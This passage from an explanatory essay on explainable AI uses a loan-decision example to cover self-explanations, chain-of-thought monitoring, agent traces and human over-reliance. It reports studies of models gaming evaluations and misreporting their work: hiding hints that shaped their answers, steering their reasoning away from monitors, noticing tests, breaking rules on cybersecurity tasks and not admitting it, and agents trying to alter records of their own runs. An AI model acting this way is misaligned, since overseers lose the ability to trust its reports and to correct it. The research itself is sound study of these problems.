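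Participants got 92.1% right with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original, excluding cases where they said they couldn't answer. Counting those as wrong gives 84.1% and 53.3%, so the gap hardly changes. Participants also needed fewer conversation turns with SimXAI, 10.0 on average instead of 12.4, and 24 of the 30 preferred it.

This is good evidence that SimXAI makes explanation tools easier to use. Some of the improvement may come from a larger language model, since the ones that interpreted questions for TalkToModel had between 60 million and 6 billion parameters, but users benefit either way. However, the study marked answers as correct if they matched the tools' output, so if the software had ranked a patient's features wrongly, a participant who repeated that ranking would have scored full marks. Finding out whether chat explanations help people decide when to follow a model's advice would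 require experiments on their decisions.

Some designers leave the checking to users. Nguyen and colleagues object to ECHO, a system whose designers accept that an answer may be wrong and suggest letting the language model try again until the user is satisfied. Bob would probably stop at the first answer that seemed likely to him, so this procedure selects for plausible answers, which may still be wrong. The lender would do better to store the tool's output beside every reply and let Bob or an auditor see both.

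### Which questions suit a general language model

Now suppose the loan officer pastes Bob's file into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether to lend. This model has no short formula and no fixed list of features, since anything in the text might affect the answer. It may also advise refusing the loan on one run and approving it on the next. Most questions in the 2020 bank still make sense, but some change meaning, and asking the chatbot is often the wrong way to answer them.

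| Category | What the officer needs to know | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the developer trained the model on | The developer's documents |
| Output | Whether "80% confident" means anything | A comparison of stated confidence with outcomes |
| Performance | How often it is right about files like these | The lender's own tests on past cases |
| How | Which instructions and tendencies affect every answer | The system prompt, and tests on many files |
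| Why, Why not | What in the file or the request led to this advice | Altered files, with the self-explanation as a lead |
| What if, How to be that, How to still be this | Whether a different file would get different advice | Repeated runs on the altered file |

The chatbot will answer any of these questions fluently, even when it has no information. If a user asks about its error rate on loans, for example, it can't check how its past advice turned out, because nobody has given it a record.

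Using a language model adds the most difficulty to How questions. "What is the system's overall logic?" has no useful short answer for a model that also writes poems and corrects spelling. The lender can make the question manageable by keeping the instructions and the file layout constant and asking only about lending. The language model and its instructions then behave much like any other model that takes in a file and returns a verdict, so engineers can use the same methods as for a scoring model.

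Because the verdicts vary, a tester should run the chatbot several times on each file and compare how often it advises refusal. Let p(x) be the share of runs in which it advises refusal for a file x. The answer to "What if he had no late payment?" is then the difference between p(x) and p(x′), where x is Bob's file and x′ is the same file without the late payment.

### Planted hints and altered files

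Some language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a self-explanation written after the answer, these steps can affect what the model answers, because it generates the answer from all the text so far. But the steps may leave out other things that influenced the answer.

Researchers test for omissions by planting a hint. A tester first gives the model a question with no hint, then adds something that points to a particular answer, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to it. The test score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint:

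disclosure rate = (switches that mention the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

For a lender, the hint might be a note in the file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal. Suppose the note turns 40 approvals into refusals, and the model's reasoning mentions the manager in 10 of them, a disclosure rate of 25%. In the other 30 cases, a loan officer would read about income and debt but not learn that the note had changed the decision. Decisions also change by chance, so the tester should run the original files several times to see how many change without the note.

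In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues used a hint of this kind by giving language models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then picked (A) more often on new questions, but their written explanations gave other reasons.

In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar test of models trained to reason at length. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of the cases where it had used them, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints.

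An unmentioned hint doesn't prove that the reasoning is false. Exame describes work from July 2026 by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can affect the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. For example, the manager's note might lead a model to focus on Bob's late payment, which might then really lead to the refusal. The reasoning would be accurate but incomplete. Bob could still reasonably complain, because he asked why the lender refused him and nobody told him about the note.

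Hints therefore measure whether a model discloses one kind of influence, chosen by the tester. They can't show that the reasons it does give are true. For that, the tester has to alter the things the explanation names, much as with a feature-based explanation. Suppose the chatbot advises refusing Bob and names his debt as the reason. The tester runs three versions of the file 50 times each:

- Bob's own file leads to 40 refusals.
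- With his debt cut from 30 to 20, there are 38.
- With the late payment removed, there are 15.

With so few runs, 40 and 38 are too close to tell apart. The test therefore gives no evidence that the debt mattered, but it clearly shows that the late payment did, so the self-explanation named the wrong feature.

The tester can also have the chatbot predict its own behaviour. If it answers a How to be that question by saying that Bob would need a debt of 16, the tester can check the claim by running the file with that change. Each run should start in a new conversation, because the chatbot may otherwise give the predicted verdict just to match its earlier answer. It also makes sense to try a few rewordings that keep the file's meaning, since phrasing alone can affect a language model's output.

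### Written reasoning as evidence

Companies and governments also study written reasoning to catch AI systems that misbehave. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines "monitorability" as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system misbehaving. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because a monitor needs only enough text to notice something wrong, whereas Bob wants the actual reasons for his refusal. If written reasoning becomes less useful to monitors, it is unlikely to become a better answer to Why.

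Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report the Institute's tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* and conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

One of these properties is that models have to write out their working to solve hard problems. When they do, part of the computation takes place in the text, where a reader can learn from it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Deciding on a loan from three figures takes much less work, so a current model could easily decide to refuse the loan before writing anything. Its written reasoning would then justify the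 decision instead of showing how the model reached it.

Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning contains. OpenAI and several universities tested this with more than 13,000 tasks that included instructions about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In their March 2026 results, reported by Shivam in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, 13 models followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later figures for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5.6 Sol complied in 16.1% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The March scores may not cover reasoning of the same length, so comparing these two OpenAI models with each other is more reliable than comparing them with the March results.

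The AI Security Institute found that models still struggle to keep something out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the Institute also tested only what models do when told to leave something out, and gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. But a lender could give such an instruction, for example by using the system prompt to tell its chatbot to take postcodes into account and never mention them. A loan officer who checked the reasoning for signs of discrimination might then find no mention of postcodes, even though the chatbot had used them.

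OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written steps, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Later training by trial and reward, or on text that other models wrote, can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call working without written steps and controlling what is written imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models get more capable. If so, testing one model's self-explanations will reveal little about its successor's, and lenders will need to repeat the test whenever they change models.

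More text doesn't necessarily help the reader either. Exame reports a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra's actions and missed 19% of those containing a violation. When it also received the full written reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. But in other experiments, the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not show, so an auditor shouldn't assume that ignoring it is better. The auditor could judge the actions first and then read the reasoning, which would at least show whether it changed the verdict.

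Testing is harder because models often recognise a test. In an OpenAI study that Exame also describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of runs of one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of OpenAI's coding agent. A model may similarly detect that a planted note about the branch manager is artificial. Testers can reduce this risk by using real files with realistic notes and by looking for influences already present, as an auditor would with postcodes.

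### Explaining what an agent did

Asking a model afterwards what it did is also unreliable. The AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks, and all five at times broke the rules to finish. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that, when asked, the models identified their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the wrongdoing. The Institute doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a person relying on their answers would still have been misled.

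These models were working as agents, taking many actions in a row, which changes what people need explained. Suppose the lender's agent collects an applicant's documents, looks up current debts, runs the scoring model and writes a recommendation. One applicant is Bob's neighbour, who has a debt of 15 and should score 0.85. The debt lookup fails, so the agent uses an old file that lists a debt of 35, gets a score of −0.15 and recommends refusal.

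If the loan officer asks "Why?", feature attribution gives a faithful answer about the scoring model. Compared with the average approved applicant, income contributed −0.8 and debt −0.75. But the neighbour doesn't have a debt of 35. He needs to know that the agent used an old figure after a lookup failed, and no explanation of the final prediction includes that.

In Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, the thing to explain is accordingly a whole sequence,

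τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s is the agent's internal state at each step, a the action it takes and o what comes back. Typical questions are why the agent chose a tool, why it abandoned a plan, how a wrong figure spread from one step to the next, and why it failed to recover from an error. The bank's Why category, with its single instance and single prediction, has no place for these.

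The researchers analysed records of an agent handling 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model read each record, without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and marked six kinds of fault. Losing track of the facts of the task, as happened with the neighbour's debt, was the fault most strongly associated with failure. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this fault and 73.5% of runs without it. That is a difference of 36 percentage points, or a relative drop of 49%, which is the figure in the paper's abstract.

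With only fifty runs and six faults, chance could have had a large effect on the results. The percentages also imply 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 and 28. A second set of tasks, on finding information on the web, is even less informative because the agent succeeded in only two of 33 attempts. The paper reports that the agent chose the wrong tool only in failed runs of these tasks, but this means little with two successes for comparison.

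Chaduvula and colleagues also tried feature attribution on the airline records. They reduced each run to six yes-or-no features, one for each fault, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP. It ranked the faults sensibly across all 50 runs, with acting against the user's intent first and losing track second. A manager could use this ranking to decide what to fix in the agent. It wouldn't show the neighbour's loan officer which step went wrong in a particular run, so the officer would still have to check the record of that run.

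### Answers from the agent's records

Few loan officers could read such a record themselves, as some run to hundreds of pages. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, built a system that converts the record into a structured report and then into a short account in plain language. It begins by splitting the task into requirements that someone could check separately, such as "establish the applicant's current debt". For every requirement at every step, it works out three things:

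- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled;
- whether the agent's own notes or inputs support that;
- whether anything that came back from a tool supports it.

A language model proposes the entries, but each "yes" has to point to a particular place in the record, and ordinary software rejects entries whose references don't fit. In four of the eight possible combinations of the three yes-or-no values, what the agent did doesn't match the evidence it had. When the neighbour's debt lookup failed and the agent went on to the scoring model, it treated the debt figure as settled without evidence of the current amount. The report would label this "ungrounded". If the lookup had succeeded and the agent had kept searching, the label would be "missed external evidence".

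The researchers tried this on 548 records from three agents answering research questions. For 32 of the records, a person built a reference report by hand. The system's reports reproduced 81.6% of the entries in the reference, on average. When they gave the same language model the record and the report format and had it fill in everything at once, the average was 6.1%.

A single discrepancy made an entry count as wrong, so the 6.1% does not mean that the rest of those reports was false. A more capable language model than the one the study used, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, might also narrow the gap. But the difference is too large for the strict scoring alone to explain, and it appeared for all three agents. The system did worst, at 64.4%, on an agent whose published records mostly contained its own reasoning and no explicit calls to outside tools.

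The plain-language accounts are closer to what the loan officer would read. Human evaluators compared accounts based on the structured report with accounts a language model wrote straight from the record. On 26 records and four criteria, the report-based account got the higher rating in 80 of 104 comparisons and the lower rating once. Evaluators thought 73% of the accounts written straight from the record covered the essential points, but they rejected 46% as unfaithful to the record. Someone who hadn't read the record could easily have accepted the unfaithful accounts.

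A language model acting as judge was too lenient here as well. It approved the overall quality of 83% of the direct accounts, while humans approved only 22% of them. It did much better when Vineis and colleagues gave it the structured report to compare against, catching 14 of the 16 accounts that humans had found unfaithful. This suggests that a lender checking agents' explanations in bulk could sensibly have people verify a sample of the structured reports and have software check the prose against the reports.

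The researchers stress that the system can explain only what the record contains. It doesn't assess whether the agent's final answer is correct, and it accepts the agent's own notes as one kind of evidence. If the lender's agent had written "debt confirmed" after the failed lookup, the report might have labelled the step "self-grounded", which counts as a match. A lender should require evidence from outside the agent for anything that affects an applicant.

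The agent must also be unable to change the record. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, though the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that the agents had succeeded in altering their reasoning. Separate software that the agent can't edit should therefore write the record.

Even a complete and secure record would show only which figures the agent sent to the scoring model and what score came back. To explain the score, someone would still have to test the scoring model.

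## Testing whether answers help people rely on a system appropriately

An explanation can match the model in every test and still leave a loan officer following bad advice. She may read that Bob's debt counted most, find that reasonable and stop asking whether the advice is right. To test for this effect, researchers have people make decisions with and without explanations, and compare their decisions when the model is right and when it is wrong.

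### Trust, agreement, accuracy and reliance

These experiments measure trust, agreement, accuracy or appropriate reliance, and an explanation can improve one while harming another. A trust questionnaire might ask people to rate how reliable the system seems, from 1 to 5. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that these ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Someone may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or may have to rely on one they distrust.

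Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the system's advice, and accuracy is the share that are correct. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to count cases where the advice was right separately from cases where it was wrong.

Suppose the lender tests its officers on 100 past applications. The model's advice is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Without explanations, the officers follow 64 of the right recommendations and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Each decision is a yes or a no, so an officer who rejects wrong advice decides correctly. The officers therefore get 64 + 12 = 76 cases right without explanations and 76 + 4 = 80 with them.

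Agreement has risen from 72 to 92 and accuracy has risen to 80, but the lender could get the same accuracy by following the model every time. The officers now catch 4 of the model's 20 errors instead of 12, so if the lender employs them to catch errors, the explanations have made them much worse at their job. A manager who looked only at agreement might miss this and conclude that the explanations work.

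With explanations, the officers reject correct advice 12 fewer times and accept wrong advice 8 more times. The explanations therefore do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

It also depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *a*, and officers follow a share F of right advice and reject a share C of wrong advice, then

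accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × C.

Explanations raise F from 0.80 to 0.95 but lower C from 0.60 to 0.20, so they improve accuracy only if the model is right more than 73% of the time. If the model is right 90% of the time, they would raise accuracy from 78% to 87.5%. If it is right 70% of the time, they would lower accuracy from 74% to 72.5%. An experimenter can therefore make the same explanations look helpful or harmful by choosing how many wrong recommendations to include.

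A final decision also doesn't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore decided once on their own, saw the advice and then decided again. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that use both decisions:

relative AI reliance = (wrong first decisions corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first decisions followed by right advice),

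relative self-reliance = (right first decisions kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first decisions followed by wrong advice).

Suppose the officers' first decisions are correct on 56 of the 80 cases with right advice and 14 of the 20 with wrong advice, and they never change a decision that the model agrees with. Without explanations, they followed 8 wrong recommendations, but they had already made 6 of those mistakes on their own, so the advice misled them only twice.

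| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 72 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Switching to the advice after disagreeing | 10 of 38 | 30 of 38 |
| Accuracy | 76 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right advice followed | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 8 of 24 (33%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 12 of 14 (86%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

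The last two rows show that the officers became more willing to defer to the system, whether or not they should. An explanation that helped them tell good advice from bad would raise one of these figures without lowering the other.

### What experiments have found

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its prediction. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

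In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

The loan study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing a question bank. They used five explanation methods to answer questions from the 2020 bank's six categories about the model's reasoning. Each of the 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group got the advice without explanations. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, a chatbot with set questions, a version of that chatbot that drew attention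 to the participant's own reasons, or a GPT-4 chatbot that let people type anything.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chatbot with set questions | Chatbot using own reasons | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
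| Average time | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

Agreement with the model rose in every group given explanations, but the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and no group matched the model's 70% accuracy. Self-reliance fell sharply in all four. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long as those with advice alone. When their first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept it only 11% of the time.

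He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand the system better than they do. In support of this, the GPT-4 group did worst at naming the features that mattered to the model, as ranked by SHAP. Participants who thought they understood the system better also tended to over-rely on it. These are correlations. Also, if the model was wrong on three of the ten applications, each person's self-reliance score was based on at most three cases. But the drop was large and appeared in every group with explanations, so it is probably not due to chance.

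Later work on written explanations suggests the same. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, explaining the AI's reasons in words increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes a proposal-review trial by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. A language model's recommendation alone to pass or reject a proposal brought participants' decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding a written rationale did not.

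*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles. On average, people who got advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who got the advice alone by only 0.09. In the loan study, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so on that scale 0.09 would be a gain of about one point.

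Even that may be too high, because the gain was 0.05 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) in the experiments with the soundest methods and 0.28 in those with the most serious risk of bias. Haag measured accuracy, so his averages could also hide the pattern in the 100-case example, where people followed more correct advice but caught fewer errors.

### When explanations have helped

An explanation is most useful when it makes the advice easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with 731 people who worked through mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money people could earn for a right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) sums up the result as showing that explanations prevent blind acceptance only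 if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. It also reports a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones.

Loan decisions are harder to check than a path through a maze, which a person can trace to the exit, because no explanation can show a loan officer that an applicant will repay. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, imagine a clinic that uses a points formula to decide which chest-pain patients need a quick review by a heart specialist. When a blood test is abnormal, a nurse changes one entry and sees the score rise from 1.5 to 2.5, past the threshold of 2. A chatbot asked about the same change replies that it depends on the overall picture. The formula is easier to check than the chatbot, but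 the check shows only that the formula works as stated, not that 2 is the right threshold.

The officer can, however, check the facts behind the advice. When the lender's agent used an outdated debt of 35 for Bob's neighbour, the useful answer would have been "debt: 35, from last year's file", because the officer could have compared that with the neighbour's current statement in seconds.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had combined in 2024. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. That fits the idea that people need to know something the model doesn't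 in order to contribute, although explanations did not account for the difference.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* offers more direct evidence from two experiments in which experts made predictions in their own field and could hand any of them over to an AI. Some experts first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic, which is the kind of answer a How question calls for. They became better at judging their own ability, so they handed over more predictions and chose better which ones to hand over. However, Raees and Papangelis list domain knowledge among the influences that worked against appropriate reliance, citing an experiment on identifying birds.

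Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see or accept a system's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. A lender that chose its interface by user satisfaction might therefore reject the most effective one.

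Deciding before seeing the model's advice is not enough to prevent over-reliance. Everyone in the loan study did so, and the groups with explanations still over-relied. The chatbot that reminded people of their own reasons also resembled cognitive forcing, but it made no significant difference to trust or appropriate reliance. Officers who see the model's advice as soon as they open a file may be even more inclined to follow it.

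Feedback may matter more than any of these. Berger and colleagues found that the typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were correct. When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair did 0.30 better, though the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 results came from conditions with both, and no study randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The finding is a good reason to run such a randomized experiment, but it doesn't yet show that feedback makes explanations work.

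Lenders can't give such feedback quickly, because a loan takes months or years to go bad. But they can give officers practice on old cases with known outcomes, or tell them where the model tends to fail. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. Performance questions cover such limitations, but the loan study left that category out. Its participants could ask in several ways why the model had made its prediction, but they couldn't ask which applicants it was often wrong about.

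### Whether choosing the question helps

A question bank rests partly on the assumption that people benefit from an answer to the question they have. The loan study can't confirm this, because everyone who got explanations could choose among them. No group got one fixed explanation per case, so the results don't show whether choosing helped, harmed or made no difference.

The study shows that making questions easier to ask isn't enough to ensure appropriate reliance. The GPT-4 chatbot gave people the most freedom in wording their questions, but its users relied on themselves less than people using the dashboard did. Participants also didn't rate any interface's explanations as significantly more useful, clear or complete than the others'. Most people in SimXAI's user study preferred the system that was easier to question, but that study didn't test their decisions.

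In Haag's analysis, the gain over advice alone was 0.11 standard deviations for feature attributions, which answer "Why" questions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which answer "How to be that" questions. The differences between types of answer were not statistically significant. No type seems best for everyone, so matching answers to people's questions might help, but these results are not evidence that it does.

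Letting people choose their own questions could help or hinder appropriate reliance. An officer who doubts one figure can ask about it directly and skip the rest. But an officer who already agrees with the model may ask only "Why?", read a list of supporting reasons and become more certain. She has no motive to ask where the model goes wrong, though she would learn more from that answer.

### Designing a test for a question bank

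The lender could settle the matter for its own bank by assigning officers at random to four groups:

- Advice only.
- Advice with a fixed Why answer for every case.
- Advice with the bank, from which officers choose their own questions.
- Advice with the answers that a partner in the choosing group picked for the same case.

The choosers and their partners see the same answers, so comparing them shows the effect of choosing. Comparing the partners with the officers who got the fixed answer shows whether the chosen answers were more useful in themselves. If the lender compared only the choosers with the fixed-answer group, it couldn't separate the two effects.

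The cases should come from past loans with known outcomes, including some that the current model would have refused. The lender has to choose carefully which wrong recommendations to include, because some borrowers default through bad luck nobody could have foreseen, and an officer who followed the advice in such a case made no mistake. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman and colleagues that many experiments don't give even a perfectly rational person enough information to find the right answer. The test should therefore include errors an officer could detect, such as an old debt figure that conflicts with a bank statement in the file.

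An explanation can be wrong whether or not the advice is. Raees and Papangelis describe how Morrison and colleagues extended the reliance measures to cover this. Ann's case would be a good one for the lender to include, because the model refuses her while the surrogate gives her a passing score. An attentive officer should notice that the explanation doesn't fit the advice. The lender could also pair sound advice with a faulty explanation, to see whether officers reject the advice because of the explanation.

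To find out how many officers it needs, the lender can start from the smallest difference it cares about. Suppose officers with advice only reject 60% of wrong recommendations, and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong recommendations needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94.

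This assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same officer tend to be alike. If each officer sees *m* wrong recommendations and the correlation between the officer's decisions on them is ρ, the lender should multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With a correlation of 0.2 and ten wrong recommendations each, it needs about 264 decisions per group, or 27 officers. With three each, it needs 44 officers per group. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 108 officers per group even with ten each.

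Few lenders have that many officers to spare, and results from online volunteers used in their place may not carry over to professionals. In *AI Knows Best?*, online workers over-relied more than tutors did in most conditions. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay people or online workers. Several lenders could pool their officers instead. Having each officer try every version would also reduce the number needed, but what people learn from one version affects how they use the next, and Haag excluded such experiments from his analysis for that reason.

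Ten wrong recommendations in a session of 40 would make the model look worse than one that is right 90% of the time. The lender can correct the accuracy figure by putting its model's real rate into the formula above, but it can't undo any suspicion that the extra errors caused. It could also test a smaller group with a realistic share of errors to see whether officers behave differently. Everyone should decide once before seeing the advice, and the lender should choose in advance which measures it will use to judge the result. If the question bank is meant to support appropriate reliance, the main measures would be the shares of right advice followed and wrong advice rejected, with trust and satisfaction as background.

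### Whether language models can stand in for human raters

Such tests are slow and expensive, so it would help if a language model could do some of the judging. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. These included clarity, actionability, faithfulness and "trust calibration" (how well an explanation helps someone trust the model being explained neither too much nor too little). GPT-5.4 produced 17,252 sets of ratings, covering SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and two methods that describe a model as a whole.

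To check the machine ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate six explanations of two models' predictions about whether one customer would leave a phone company. For the four explanations without charts, they compared average human and machine ratings on each of the eight qualities, giving 32 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.69, which they call strong.

That figure combines agreement about which qualities explanations tend to have with agreement about which explanations are better. If people and GPT-5.4 both find explanations in general clear but hard to act on, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is better. A lender using GPT-5.4 to choose between two explanations needs it to rank them as people do on each quality, and the results there were erratic. The correlation was 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, 0.39 for clarity, 0.20 for trust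 calibration and −0.89 for actionability, where GPT-5.4 nearly reversed people's ranking. Each correlation comes from only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24, so the researchers are right to treat these results as exploratory.

Ratings also depend on which language model gives them. Ratings by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had correlations of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the quality being rated. Claude's ratings had about zero correlation with those of the smaller Mistral Small 4 for simplicity and overall interpretability.

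GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings need particular caution. GPT-5.4 was given the explanation and some facts about the case, but couldn't run the model being explained to check its ratings. Its input also included the method that had produced each explanation, so its high ratings for SHAP may partly reflect text about SHAP in its training data. The ratings had a correlation of only −0.13 with the results of a deletion test. They agreed much better with measures of how stable an explanation is, but SHAP scored higher than LIME on both the ratings and the stability measures, which could account for much of that agreement.

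Human ratings of explanations do not measure reliance, so a language model that reproduced them exactly would not measure it either. In the loan study, people rated explanations from the dashboard and the GPT-4 chatbot about equally, but they kept far fewer of their correct decisions with the chatbot.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using language models to screen large numbers of explanations and find those that people should examine more closely, rather than to replace human evaluation. A lender could reasonably do this to remove confusing wording before a trial, ideally using more than one model and without telling the models which explanation method was used.

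The lender could go further and have a language model play the loan officer and make the decisions. XAI-Arena collected only ratings, so it provides no evidence for or against this. The lender would first have to show that simulated officers follow and reject the same advice as real ones, especially when the advice is wrong, and that would require the human trial the simulation was meant to replace.

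## Using the answers to support a claim of transparency

A claim that a system is transparent should specify who can learn what about it, and what evidence supports the answers. "Our loan model is transparent" specifies none of this, so nobody can check it. The lender could instead make a claim that an auditor could test in an afternoon: refused applicants can learn what change to their file would have led to approval, and staff confirm each answer by running the changed file through the model.

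The claim also needs a date and a model version, since retraining can make a true answer false. The audience matters too, because a lender may tell its loan officers how often the model is wrong and tell applicants nothing. The system would then be fairly transparent to the officers but opaque to an applicant like Bob.

### What a count of answered questions means

Suppose the lender advertises that its system "answers all nine categories" of the 2020 bank. This is a claim about coverage, and answering one question in each category, or nine of about 50, would make it true. It would still be true if the answers came from the surrogate that leaves out the postcode rule, or if loan officers made worse decisions after reading them.

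Separate counts would be more informative. Suppose the lender answers 45 of 50 questions and tests 12 of those answers against the model, and 10 pass. Coverage is 90%, but the lender has evidence that its answers are true for only 20% of the questions. It might prefer to publish the pass rate of 83% (10 out of 12), but it could raise that figure by testing only the answers it was sure of. All these percentages also give "What does the score mean?" the same weight as "For which applicants is the model often wrong?"

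The Austrian dispute that led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows that a company can give an answer that is no good. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a bad risk. The company behind the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told CK that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the actual profiling.

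An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. When CK asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce that ruling, the council rejected her application, saying the company had met its duty, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. An auditor who checks only whether questions have been answered could make the same mistake.

### A record that an auditor could check

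The lender can keep a record with one row for each question in the bank, even those it can't answer. The three rows below use results from the earlier examples, including the trial with loan officers and the later defaults among self-employed borrowers.

| Question and who asks it | Answer | Method | Test of the answer | Test with users | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
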